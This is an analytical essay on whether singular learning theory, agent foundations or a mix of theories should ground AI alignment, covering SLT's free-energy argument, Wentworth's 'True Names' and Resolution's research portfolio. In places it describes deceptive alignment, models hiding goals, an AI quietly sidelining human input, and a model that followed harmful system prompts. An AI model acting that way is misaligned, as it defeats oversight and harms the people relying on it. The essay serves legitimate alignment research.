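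The claim about alignment methods is mostly right as a description. In instruction tuning, developers continue training on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses and their preferences guide further training. In constitutional AI, a written set of principles replaces many of those human judgements. In the conference talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) points out that developers use the same techniques to make models more capable. For example, they train models to reason better by using reinforcement learning with an automatic check of mathematical answers in place of human preferences.

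When an audience member asked why data should matter more than the other ingredients, Hoogland answered that one architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations. This is decent evidence that data has a large influence, but it doesn't make the other choices unimportant. In Hoogland's own account, the loss landscape depends on the architecture as well as the data, and the path training takes through it depends on the optimiser.

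The theory applies less readily to reinforcement learning. Watanabe's theorems require independent examples, but an agent's actions partly determine its later training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that any foundational theory has to cover this case, and that doing so means building on statistics that does not require independence. The gap is important because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models and agents.

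The cleanest evidence for the effect of data on structure comes from small systems. Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data earliest and most robustly. Small language models first learn which words tend to follow which, then longer phrases, and later more complex patterns such as matching nested brackets. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call a pattern "deeper" if networks learn it more readily and more stably.

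Murfet uses this notion of depth to explain a worry he takes from Nate Soares, that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Arithmetic accounts for many things in the world, so a model trained on a broad sample of the world might learn it deeply. The good behaviour that developers add by fine-tuning accounts for much less, so the model might learn it shallowly. When conditions change, the shallow structure could break first and leave a model that is still competent but no longer well behaved. This explanation fits the finding that current safety fine-tuning is easy to undo. In the AXRP interview, Murfet describes how SLT might one day measure which structures are deep, but he calls this a motivating story that doesn't yet have much support.

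Some deep patterns may also be dangerous in themselves. Many different goals are easier to achieve with more resources and influence, so a model could learn to seek these whatever it was trained to do. Murfet's example is the "Queen's dilemma", a pattern that nobody would have to put into the data on purpose. A highly capable AI that has learned that people make comparatively poor decisions might sideline their input without openly contradicting them.

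*Embryology of AI*, a 2025 Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Hoogland and Murfet, illustrates the claim that equal scores can hide different structure. The host, Nathan Labenz, recalls that networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, can learn at least two different algorithms that both give the right answers. This example alone doesn't support the claim about behaviour, because both algorithms work on the task the network was trained for. The CoinRun agent did behave differently from what its training score suggested, but that result concerns what the agent did and not the structure inside it. The position paper's argument requires differences in structure and behaviour to occur together in large models.

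Hoogland gives two reasons why a model's loss doesn't determine its later behaviour. Loss is an average, so two models can have the same loss but make different mistakes on the training data. Models can also behave identically on the training data and differently later, as in CoinRun. The worst case is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training only because it is pretending to be aligned. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote Watanabe's warning that checking the parameter of a singular model does not show whether the model has learned what its designer intended.

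Labenz describes an incident in which Anthropic accidentally left out a safety dataset about harmful system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should act, while training Claude 4. The resulting model followed such instructions when it should have refused. This supports the argument's claim that changing the data changes behaviour, but it also counts against the need for theory, because Anthropic found the problem with ordinary behavioural tests and fixed it. The tests worked because someone already knew to try harmful instructions. The case for theory rests on failures that nobody has thought to test for, and we can't infer how many of those there are from an incident that testers caught.

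Even if all six claims are true, they only establish a need for *some* theory of the chain from data to behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues ask for foundations in Bayesian statistics "as well as other mathematical, statistical and physical frameworks". In *SLT for AI Safety*, the first in a sequence of forum posts drawn from the paper, Hoogland (2025) calls SLT one of the best bets for an eventual unified theory and lists several other promising ideas about deep learning alongside it. The reason to choose SLT is that it deals specifically with models in which many parameter settings fit the data equally well, which is the source of the problem described here.

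### A competition between two solutions

The paper's main example uses the free energy formula to show how training could favour a misaligned solution even when the data are right. It considers two regions of parameter space, one containing a simple but misaligned solution and the other a complex, aligned solution that fits the data slightly better.

The paper gives no numbers, so suppose the misaligned solution has a loss that is higher by 0.01 and a learning coefficient $\lambda$ that is lower by 20. Ignoring the smaller terms, the logarithm of the posterior odds in its favour after $n$ examples is

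$$-0.01\,n + 20\log n$$

| Examples $n$ | Fit | Simplicity | Log-odds for the misaligned solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −10 | +138 | +128 |
| 2,000 | −20 | +152 | +132 |
| 10,000 | −100 | +184 | +84 |
| 19,800 | −198 | +198 | about 0 |
| 100,000 | −1,000 | +230 | −770 |

At 10,000 examples the misaligned solution is more probable by a factor of roughly $10^{36}$. Its advantage has been shrinking since about 2,000 examples, but a Bayesian learner would still choose it with near certainty. The two solutions become equally probable near 19,800 examples, and by 100,000 the aligned solution is more probable by an even larger factor.

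The crossover point depends on how often the two solutions differ. A loss gap of 0.01 could mean that the misaligned solution has an extra loss of 1 on one example in a hundred. If that happens on only one example in a thousand, the gap is 0.001 and the crossover moves to about 250,000 examples. At one in ten thousand, it moves to about 3 million. If the two solutions never differ on the training data, as in CoinRun, there is no crossover.

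This matters because the situations in which people most need an AI system to behave well may be rare in its training data. In the example, the developers have made aligned behaviour the single best fit to the data source, but if the learner has too few examples, it finds a simplification of what they asked for instead. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues summarise this as "perfect specification is not enough". The danger is presumably greatest in fine-tuning, where developers have far fewer examples than in the first, broad stage of training.

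The calculation assumes that the misaligned solution is the simpler one, with the lower learning coefficient $\lambda$. If the aligned solution had the lower $\lambda$, it would be favored at every dataset size, and its log-odds at 10,000 examples would be +284. The example is therefore alarming mostly because of this assumption.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that human values involve many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions, which a model may need a lot of structure to represent accurately. They imagine developers supplying a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and they think there will be a shortcut that satisfies the specification on most inputs and needs fewer effective parameters. They add that developers often compress models to run them on phones or robots, which sacrifices some accuracy for lower complexity and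 would make the problem worse.

These reasons are plausible but not strong. A solution with a long description can still have a low learning coefficient, as the lookup table does. In the AXRP interview, Murfet describes a setting with idealised computers where Bayesian learning favours programs that tolerate small errors in execution, even if they are somewhat longer than fragile ones. It is also unclear whether a deceptive model would be simpler than an honest one. To pass as aligned, a deceptive model has to represent what its developers want well enough to imitate it, as well as its own goal.

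A preference for simplicity can help or hurt developers, and the formula alone does not determine which. In an experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite in support of their argument, small transformers trained on regression problems first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex, more accurate one, as the formula predicts. In this case, the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one had memorised its training tasks.

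Alignment researchers have disagreed for years about whether the simplicity of certain dangerous programs creates a risk that training will find them. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger have argued that it does, while Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have objected that such arguments go well beyond the evidence. Murfet thinks the arguments for this risk justify further research, but that people may have become too frightened by them.

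### Why experiments might not be enough

Hoogland's main argument for theory is historical. Engineers improved early steam engines by tinkering, and higher pressures brought greater efficiency. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A select committee of the House of Commons investigated and recommended wrought iron in place of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. The committee also asked, according to Hoogland, for longer-term research into why engines behaved as they did, and thermodynamics followed some decades later.

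He matches each recommendation with a current practice in AI: better materials with models that are easier to interpret, safety valves with guardrails, and pressure tests with evaluations for dangerous capabilities. In this comparison, AI lacks an equivalent of thermodynamics.

The comparison suggests that theory helps when engineers push a technology into extreme conditions, but this is a weaker conclusion than he wants, because the practical measures came before the theory. Steam engineers could also learn from explosions that killed ten people. If an AI failure could be too large to learn from, we need theory beforehand more than they did, but the history of steam is then a poor guide to whether the theory will be ready in time.

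Murfet gave an earlier version of the analogy in a forum comment, saying that nobody needs thermodynamics to build a train engine but people probably need it to build a rocket. He also acknowledged that thermodynamics made engines more powerful, and that a theory of deep learning could speed up the development of dangerous systems as well as help to align them. He thought some risk was worth taking because developers seem to know enough already to reach human-level AI but not enough to align it. In the AXRP interview he adds that he would reconsider if capabilities progress stalled and theory looked likely to restart it.

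Murfet also makes a more general argument in the same comment. If the aspects of intelligence that matter for alignment are universal, arising for basic reasons in very different kinds of system, researchers can study them and reasonably expect the results to hold at larger scales. Otherwise, developers have to get lucky, and stay lucky as systems grow. He compares studying these universal aspects to studying logical inductors, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before they can prove them. He also warns that SLT is not yet a theory of deep learning and might meet fundamental obstacles to becoming one.

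This is why Murfet puts so much weight on experiments that test a theory. In a later exchange with a sceptic, he claimed that a fundamental theory confirmed by experiments supports far more conclusions than experiments alone. A stand-alone experiment shows how the tested model behaves, while a confirmed theory also gives researchers reasons to expect the same result elsewhere and some idea of when it won't hold.

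Murfet gives an example in The Cognitive Revolution interview. Sparse autoencoders split a network's internal activity into features that people can often recognise. Suppose researchers use them to understand a model, and its developers then train it further. Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, suggested to Murfet that further training probably reuses the existing features and circuits. Murfet agrees that the experimental evidence fits this, but he doubts that checking case by case leads to a high level of assurance, because there is no theory of how the features relate to the training process or how stable they are.

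The sceptic accepted that Timaeus's experiments showed SLT making correct, non-trivial predictions. But he thought they did not show that the theory was useful, since researchers could have answered the same questions by direct experiment. He said he would change his mind substantially if SLT notably improved predictions of how models behave after training. Murfet conceded that "the pudding has yet to arrive". They agreed fairly closely on the evidence but differed on how much to expect from basic science that does not yet offer a direct way to make models safer.

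### Two objections and a concession

One of the two objections that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer is that theory is unnecessary. Machine learning reached its present capabilities with almost no understanding of how structure relates to generalisation, so perhaps alignment can succeed without it too. They reply with the examples of the steam engine and of nuclear power stations, which nobody could run safely without nuclear physics and thermodynamics. In the AXRP interview, Murfet adds that he thinks deep learning succeeded because the problem was in some sense easy, and that this gives no reason to expect alignment to be easy too. Murfet's point seems right, but it doesn't show that alignment is hard in a way that theory would fix.

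The other objection is that the necessary understanding is out of reach, so people should work on guardrails and policy instead. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond that researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find rich structure in large language models, and suggest that larger models might even be easier to interpret. They also cite the physicist Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the inside of a star seemed inaccessible, but that an understanding of it could still be connected to observation. Sparse autoencoders are good evidence that networks are not hopelessly opaque, but much weaker evidence that anyone can follow the full chain from data to behaviour. The example of the stars also leaves out the problems that stayed unsolved. They concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be intractable.

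*SLT for AI Safety* concedes that success would not be enough to guarantee safety and would increase the burden on other areas of safety work. It says fundamental progress "may be necessary", but only if current methods are not already on course to solve inner alignment. The sequence was meant to explain the applications in three further posts, on interpretability, alignment and present-day safety, but in August 2026 its opening post still listed all three as upcoming.

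### What kind of foundation the case supports

The case is strongest for SLT as an explanatory foundation. If developers control AI systems mainly through training data, a theory of how data shapes a model's internal structure, and how that structure produces behaviour, would explain how models become aligned or misaligned. SLT is a serious candidate for part of that theory, although other theories might also fill that role.

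Using the theory to provide assurance that a model is aligned is still a research aim. Supporters hope to infer a model's internal structure from the geometry of its loss landscape, and to produce the structure they want by designing the training data. The competition between two solutions gives developers a reason to worry about a model, but they can't yet tell which solution it has learned.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues define alignment as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. Their argument is about how training could produce such a system. They take for granted what it means for a system to try, so their case does not offer a conceptual foundation.

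## The case that a theory of learning is not a theory of agents or goals

Researchers in agent foundations study what it means for a system to have a goal or try to do something, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take for granted. From the agent foundations point of view, someone could explain completely how training shaped a network and still be unable to say whether it is aligned.

A brief search found no agent-foundations researcher who has made this objection against SLT by name. The closest is a remark by Alex Altair, who has worked on agent foundations since 2022. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he puts most questions about machine learning outside the scope of his research, including theorems about particular transformer architectures. He adds that someone should certainly work on them, and that far more people already do than work on agent foundations. The objection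 therefore has to be reconstructed from what Altair, John Wentworth and others have written about their field. None of them is committed to every step.

### Why Wentworth wants a theory of goals

Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) starts from a deliberately crude plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to bring about the good ones. Wentworth expects it to fail in two ways. People will sometimes label a bad outcome as good, and the AI will then learn to produce things that merely look good to them. Even when the labels are right, the AI may learn a goal that matches them only in the training environment, as the CoinRun agent did.

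In both cases the AI behaves roughly well at first, but goes wrong when it gets very good at pursuing a slightly wrong target. In Wentworth's story, a Soviet nail factory made tiny useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and heavy lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight. This is *Goodhart's law*: a measure that normally tracks what people want stops doing so once someone optimises hard for it.

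Wentworth thinks a good enough definition can escape Goodhart's law, and he argues for this with an example from electronics. Suppose engineers worry that a secure device leaks information by radio, and design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal signals. An adversary can still learn something from the leak. For instance, suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is its square. The correlation is zero, but the leak reveals whether the internal signal was 0, which is about 0.92 of the signal's 1.58 bits of information. If the engineers instead make the *mutual information* zero, the two signals are statistically independent, and the adversary can learn nothing about the internal signal from the leak.

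Wentworth calls a definition that holds up under this much pressure a "True Name". He wants True Names for concepts including optimisation, goals, world models and abstraction. He argues that with True Names for optimisers and goals, researchers could inspect a trained system directly and find out whether it contained an optimiser with a goal very different from the intended one. SLT's supporters also hope to inspect trained systems, but in Wentworth's view, inspectors need a mathematical definition of what they are looking for.

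The electronics example is weaker than it looks. In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, one reader objected that real hardware has error tolerances, so nobody can know that a physical device leaks exactly nothing, and a workable plan has to allow for some failure. The example also shows only that one concept has a robust definition, and goals might not have one. But a more modest version of the argument still holds, because engineers who did not know the difference between correlation and mutual information would have certified the leaky device.

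### No term for a goal

SLT's formula for the posterior contains a prior, a loss and a number of examples. The free energy formula adds the learning coefficient $\lambda$ and the multiplicity. None of these terms refers to what a system is trying to achieve, and we can construct two systems that share all of them but pursue opposite goals.

Take a network that gives every outcome a score $s$, and let it predict that a person will prefer outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ with probability

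$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(x) - s(y))}}$$

Developers use networks much like this in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Train one copy on people's real choices and another on the same choices with every answer reversed. The score is a weighted sum computed in the last layer, so changing the sign of all the weights in that layer turns $s$ into $-s$. If $\tilde{w}$ is the setting $w$ with those signs changed, then

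$$L_{\text{reversed}}(w) = L_{\text{real}}(\tilde{w})$$

The two loss landscapes are mirror images. If the prior is symmetric about zero, mirror-image regions have equal volume, so matching solutions have the same learning coefficient and free energy. A machine that searched for the highest-scoring outcome would give people what they most like if it used the first network and what they most dislike if it used the second.

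Supporters can fairly answer that the learning coefficient is defined relative to a source of data, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out, and that these two networks have different sources. The second network would have a very high loss on people's real choices, which would distinguish it from the first.

The more serious case is when two solutions fit the same data about equally well. Their learning coefficients may differ, which gives researchers a reason to expect one over the other, but they still need to know which solution is aligned. In the position paper's main example, the authors just ask the reader to think of one region as "misaligned" and the other as "aligned". Every line of the derivation would still hold if the two labels were swapped.

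Deceptive alignment would be an even worse case, because models with a wide range of goals could behave the same way during training, and the loss could not distinguish them. If such a model also stored its goal in a small part of the network, apart from its abilities, changing the goal might hardly change the learning coefficient either. Nate Soares, however, quoted in a LessWrong discussion, expects the first minds people build to be a mess of interconnected kludges with no clearly separate goal. In a network like that, a difference in goals would probably affect much more of the structure, giving SLT more to measure.

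A theory can help explain goals without having a term for them. Newton's mechanics has no term for a bridge, but engineers use it to build bridges because they can describe a bridge as masses and forces. To use SLT in the same way, someone has to describe a goal as a property of parameter settings or of the functions they compute. That is easy for CoinRun, where researchers can watch which way the character runs, but nobody has such a description for a general-purpose model.

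### What "trying" means

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues open their paper with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. They say defining alignment by what a system is trying to do is enough for their paper, and they set aside the question of whose purposes should guide the machine. They never return to what "trying" means, and neither of the two objections they answer is about it.

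The paper also relies on an idea about agents at one point. Its worry that models will learn to seek resources and influence is, in the paper's words, partly "a claim about what rational agents would want" and partly a hypothesis about which patterns large networks discover. Researchers can study the hypothesis by training networks, but the claim needs an account of rational agents, which the paper takes from other work.

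Trying is surprisingly hard to define. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair describes optimisation as a process that steers a system's state into a smaller region of the possible states. A ball rolling down a hill seems to fit this description, as does a cap that keeps water in a bottle, but few people would say that either is trying to do anything. Altair lists both as test cases, along with biological evolution and humans, and wants a definition that sorts them sensibly. He suggests that an agent also has something like a model of the world and a boundary with inputs and outputs. One of his research problems is how to determine whether a machine learning system is, or contains, an agent. Anyone applying the position paper's definition of alignment to an actual network would need the answer.

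Agent foundations does not have the answer yet either. *Deconfusion*, a page on the wiki of Altair's research group Dovetail, says that researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable but have not managed to define them.

The best-known candidate treats an agent as an expected utility maximiser, a system that acts as if it gave every outcome a number and chose the action with the highest average. Coherence theorems support this idea. In a 2022 interview with AXRP, Wentworth summarises them as showing, roughly, that if a system makes trades and nobody can pump money out of it, it is an expected utility maximiser. He looked for the utility function of a financial market, since markets are very hard to pump money out of, and found a known result in economics that even an ideal market need not have one.

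Two people who trade only when both agree can avoid exploitation without maximising a single utility function. Suppose they jointly own a painting, and one prefers landscapes while the other prefers portraits. They will not swap a landscape for a portrait, or a portrait for a landscape. A single utility function could explain this only by rating the two paintings equally. A landscape plus £10 would then be better than a portrait, so they should trade their portrait for it, but the one who prefers portraits still refuses. Nobody can exploit the pair, because every trade has to please both of them. A large network of many interacting parts could easily be more like the pair than like either person.

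*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* opens Wentworth's side with the complaint that the alignment field doesn't understand the most basic theory of agents. The real Wentworth said the dialogue never importantly misrepresented him. The complaint supports only half of the case against SLT, because it confirms that a theory of agents is missing and that SLT is not it, but also means that critics can't point to a finished alternative. There is some doubt about the complaint within the field, too. *We are confused about agency*, written by someone deeply engaged in agent foundations, calls its title phrase a "common membership signal" of that field's research culture and expresses uncertainty about whether it is true.

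SLT's supporters can also reply that measurement sometimes comes before definition. Instrument makers were building thermometers in the seventeenth century, but William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, did not propose a temperature scale independent of the properties of any particular substance until 1848. He relied on a science of heat that thermometers had helped to create. Perhaps researchers can similarly measure how structure forms in networks first, and use those measurements to find out what a goal is.

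This is a good reply to anyone who insists that all the definitions must come first. But thermometer makers could check their instruments, because people can feel which of two baths is hotter, and water freezes and boils at fairly constant temperatures. The nearest equivalent for goals is a model that researchers have trained to pursue a known goal, and so far this works best for simple goals in simple environments. Behaviour can't serve as a check when a model conceals its goal.

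### Results that hold for any mechanism

Altair's own comparison is with the theory of computation. People had followed step-by-step procedures for thousands of years before anyone defined what such a procedure is. In 1936 Alan Turing defined it using a simple imaginary machine, which let him prove results about every possible computer. For example, he proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This holds whether the computer is made of silicon chips or gears, or is a clerk with a pencil.

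In a LessWrong post of August 2025, *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Altair argues that agency, like computation, does not depend on the material that implements it. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory of computation without knowing about transistors, if they had badly needed to. They had enough experience of calculating machines to find the right concepts, and could have reasoned out the rest. He believes researchers today have enough experience of agents to do the same, by finding the right mathematical objects and proving theorems about them.

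SLT is narrower than a theory of agents, because all its results concern models with parameters that learn from data. They don't apply to handwritten programs, and they might not apply to a system designed by another AI, the case that worries people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In the comments on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* (2026), one defender of agent foundations points out that an AI able to invent new kinds of AI could make today's designs irrelevant. On this view, a complete theory of training will not lead anyone to the key results about agents, just as a complete theory of how transistors switch would not have led anyone to Turing's result on the halting problem.

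The comparison assumes that agency resembles computation, but there is little evidence that it does. One critic of Altair's post suspects that computation is nearly unique in having a neat formal definition. Many other intuitive ideas have never had one, and nobody knows in advance whether agency will. Mateusz Bagiński, who is sympathetic to Altair, thinks a theory of agency might be more like the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to observe and simulate the rest. Altair's history is also doubtful. He writes that Turing wanted to understand computation to build better computers, but two commenters replied that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics and that the practical work came later.

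*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026), a post still under revision, separates the theory of computation into four levels, from most to least general: what an ideal machine can compute at all; complexity classes, which group problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input; what is feasible in our universe; and what a particular chip or brain does. The post raises the question of which level a theory of agency would be on. The answer matters a lot for SLT, because if the useful facts about agents are all at the most general level, it makes no difference how a system learned. If some of them depend on which agents a realistic process can produce, then a theory of learning is part of the subject.

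Today's most capable AI systems come from training, and those built in the near future probably will too. In the same 2026 discussion, another commenter was sceptical of every claim about *all* minds, and expected that the superintelligence we eventually get will depend heavily on the path from present systems. This seems right to me for the first dangerous systems.

 Systems designed by later AIs are a different matter, and SLT may have little bearing on them.

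A theory of agents could be too narrow as well. *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* says that thinking can be largely separate from wanting, and prefers the name "foundations of intelligent systems" to "agent foundations". If that is correct, some very capable models won't be agents in any strict sense, and theorems about agents won't apply to them.

### The charge that agent foundations is untestable

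Altair writes in the LessWrong post that he finds it hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to his work. In the longest reply, a critic who does not work in AI safety argued that experiments are how people find out whether a piece of mathematics describes anything real. The critic added that mathematicians have produced many elegant structures that never found a use, and that we mostly hear about the few that did. Humans and language models can both be studied, and both are at least somewhat like agents, so the critic saw no reason to trust a theory of agency about future AI if it has no consequences for either of them. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which physicists have criticised for dealing with energies that no experiment can reach.

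Altair answered that he does want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years, he did not yet have one that made strong claims, so there was nothing to test, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more years. The commenter aysja defended work from first principles by listing its successes, including Einstein's thought experiments and Turing's machines, and added that most experiments come to nothing too. The critic replied that scientists had later tested the successful physical theories. That reply is convincing about physics but applies less well to Turing's theorems, which needed proof rather than experiment.

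One prediction comes from Cole Wyeth, who reported in the same discussion that he had expected language models to do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting sequences from Solomonoff's ideal distribution, which favours the output of short programs. Apparently they do. Wyeth called the connection very loose, and said the intuition behind it belonged to agent foundations "or at least" to the foundations of learning. So the example is better evidence for a theory of learners than for a theory of goals.

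Someone who had given a talk on agent foundations in Tokyo made the complaint more sympathetically in the comments on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*. Researchers had been developing mathematics meant for any agent since 2014, and machines that could at least simulate agency had been available since 2022. The commenter asked why nobody had used interpretability tools to find out whether ChatGPT follows one of the field's decision theories, or how Gemini updates its beliefs. A negative result would be interesting too, since it might show why the mathematics doesn't carry over to real systems.

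Defenders reply that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and that it may be too late once it does. This is a reason to want theory, but it doesn't help anyone choose between theories. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) proposes experimenting on current models by deliberately creating small, contained examples of dangerous phenomena such as deception, measuring them, and building the general theory from the results. It argues from the history of science that theory needs a huge amount of evidence and constant contact with practice. SLT is better placed by this standard, because researchers can compare at least some of its predictions with what happens in small networks.

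The charge seriously weakens the claim that agent foundations is already the foundation of alignment, but it does much less to support SLT. A theory can pass every test of its claims about learning and still have no account of goals, so the critics' objection to SLT would stand even if agent foundations failed completely.

### Knowing how to shape a system and knowing what to aim for

Even if SLT's supporters succeed and developers can design training data that reliably produces any internal structure they choose, developers would still have to decide which structure to produce. Wentworth's first kind of failure, in which people label bad outcomes as good, would remain. A network that learned perfectly from those labels would pursue things that look good to people, and Wentworth imagines this leading to a world built to look wonderful with nothing behind the façade.

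Labelling mistakes of this kind are failures of outer alignment, while SLT is a tool for inner alignment. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the two problems together can cause serious failures under strong optimisation, even if the model behaves approximately as intended in many situations. The position paper's main example assumes a perfect specification, which is reasonable in an argument about what can still go wrong in training, but the specification must still come from elsewhere.

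One answer, which Wentworth concedes, is that people often get what they want without defining it. Competition and reputation gave people decent nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets, and one-time pads, a method of encryption, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. Developers might likewise convey a good enough target through examples. Wentworth replies that people also made repeated and often disastrous mistakes with markets and encryption, because it was not obvious which parts were essential. The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone could still correct a failure after it happened.

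Some people hope that SLT could help with the target as well. In *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, kave interviews a researcher called Garrett, who wants to build on SLT to solve value learning, the problem of getting an AI to learn what people value. The critics' argument shows that the existing theorems don't solve this problem, but it doesn't rule out building on SLT to do so.

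Agent foundations does not choose a target either, since knowing what a goal is does not tell anyone which goal to give a machine. But it might make some safer targets available. Altair expects there to be precise concepts of a corrigible agent and of a powerful optimiser that does not rapidly improve itself. If he is right, developers could aim for one of those instead of trying to capture all of human values. To write training data for corrigibility with much confidence, they would need to know what separates a corrigible system from one that has merely been obedient so far.

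Soares and Fallenstein's diamond-making agent has the same difficulty. With enough help from SLT, its developers might confirm that it had learned exactly the pattern in a million labelled stones. But if the agent later adopted a different theory of physics, several ways of extending that pattern would fit all million labels, and the developers would need to know which one they had meant.

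## The view that it is one foundation among several

A middle position in the dispute holds that SLT supplies part of a foundation for alignment and other theories supply the rest. The developers of the diamond-making agent, for example, need to control what it learns and also decide what it should learn, and on this view the two tasks require different theories.

The main statement of the position is the June 2026 launch announcement of Resolution (first named Sequent), which brought Timaeus together with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Timaeus had expected to broaden its research agenda over time since its own launch announcement, so the position is not a retreat from an earlier claim that SLT was enough.

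### Knobs and settings

According to Resolution, SLT is one route to understanding how networks learn and generalise, but it isn't enough on its own. It "might give us the knobs", meaning the points in training where an intervention most influences a model's behaviour, but "not the settings for those knobs", meaning what that behaviour should be.

Suppose measurements showed that a language model's way of treating mistaken users forms during one short stretch of fine-tuning. Its developers would then know when to change the training data. They would still have to decide whether the model should correct the user, defer or ask a question, and they could not settle that by measuring the loss landscape.

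Murfet and Hoogland are both founders of Resolution, so two of SLT's main advocates have acknowledged this limit. It is close to the critics' point that someone has to choose a target before anyone can train a model to hit it. Even the knobs are still something the founders hope for, as the word "might" indicates.

In Resolution's plan, the settings come mainly from *scalable oversight* rather than agent foundations. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda for outside researchers, describes scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding AI behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Suppose one system claims that a 1,000-step calculation gives a certain answer, and the other denies it. Each states what it thinks the halfway result was. If they disagree there,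 the mistake is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. After about ten halvings, they disagree about a single step, which a person can check. Most important questions are messier than this, but the hope is that a judge can settle a large question by checking small parts of it.

Resolution gives two examples of how theories of learning would work together with scalable oversight, one of which it calls "reachable equilibria". Proofs about debate often concern an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater could do better by changing only its own. A proof might show that debaters are honest at equilibrium, but training may never reach that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move at random a third of the time, but two learners that always play the best reply to the other's last move never find it. If both start with rock, both switch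 to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and keep cycling.

Resolution therefore calls debate useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them, and wants researchers to use learning theory and game theory to work out which equilibria training will reach. UK AISI had already put narrower versions of the problem to researchers. It asked whether learning theory can detect if the models have reached a local minimum, and whether there is a critical learning rate (the size of each training step) that guarantees that debate training ends at an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy.

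SLT does not yet answer these questions. The free energy formula compares regions of one model's parameter space under a fixed source of data, while a debater's training data change as its opponent learns. UK AISI's agenda raises the same difficulty for reinforcement learning in general.

The other example is "knowing and setting knobs". Expert judgement is expensive, so developers need to know where to use it. Suppose they have 2,000 hours of it for a training run with 20 equal stages. Without a theory, they might spend 100 hours on each stage. If learning theory showed that two of the stages largely fixed the behaviour they cared about, they could spend 1,000 hours on each of those. Resolution also expects help here from research on *personas*, which looks for a small number of dimensions along which a model's behaviour varies. Scalable oversight would then determine how to use the experts'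 time to find the right settings.

This plan addresses one of Wentworth's two kinds of failure, in which people label bad outcomes as good, because better oversight means fewer wrong labels. It does less about the other kind, in which the labels are right and the model still learns the wrong goal. For example, perfect oversight of CoinRun's training levels would not have changed what the agent learned. The plan leaves the task of telling the two possible goals apart to its learning theory half, which has no account of what would make it true that the agent has one goal rather than the other.

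### Parts of one foundation or separate bets

Resolution describes its portfolio in two ways that don't quite fit together. It says it is placing a range of bets, all of which could fail, and that success in any of them would give people more confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. This makes SLT and the other theories alternatives. But the founders also say that partial success in one area can fill a gap left by partial success in another, which makes the theories complementary.

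The chance of success depends heavily on how many research areas alignment needs. Suppose each of five areas has an independent 30% chance of succeeding. If one success is enough, the chance is about 83%. If alignment needs two particular areas to succeed, the chance is 9%, and if it needs all five, the chance is about 0.2%. The founders answer that areas which fill each other's gaps need less progress each, so each area's chance goes up. That argument is reasonable where one area's strengths match another's gaps. SLT and scalable oversight complement each other well on when and how to intervene in training, but neither provides a definition of a goal.

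The knobs-and-settings statement fits the second description much better. A developer who has knobs but no settings cannot align anything, and Resolution says that oversight runs into obstacles without an understanding of which rules of thumb models are likely to learn. Resolution's own best example implies that SLT could not support alignment alone if the other foundations failed, though people who call it "one foundation among several" may mean that it could.

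This pair of theories comes first partly because of who the founders were. Timaeus brought SLT, and the AISI researchers, including Irving, who helped to develop debate, brought scalable oversight. The founders say that their experience of working together was one of the main reasons for joining forces. The pairing therefore reflects what the two groups had to offer each other rather than an analysis of everything that alignment requires, and different founders might have chosen a different central example.

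In the portfolio, SLT shares the learning theory heading with other theories of deep learning and with *computational mechanics*, which studies what a system has to represent to predict well. Agent foundations shares the game theory heading with mechanism design (designing rules that lead self-interested players to a good result) and the study of players that can read each other's source code. In the comments on the launch post, Resolution's *Sequent*, one reader recommended adding research into alignment targets, saying it informs everything else. This is a real gap, since none of the five headings covers what the target should be. Another reader thought that work on the portfolio would implicitly develop a unified outlook on alignment.

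Resolution has since announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and the need for computing power. The grant is meant to put rigorous alignment research on a more even footing with the leading AI companies, and either to speed up progress towards higher-confidence alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Resolution plans to spend the money on researchers and on computing for partly automated reasoning and small and medium-sized experiments, but not on large training runs. A small part of the base grant will go to research elsewhere and to shared community infrastructure.

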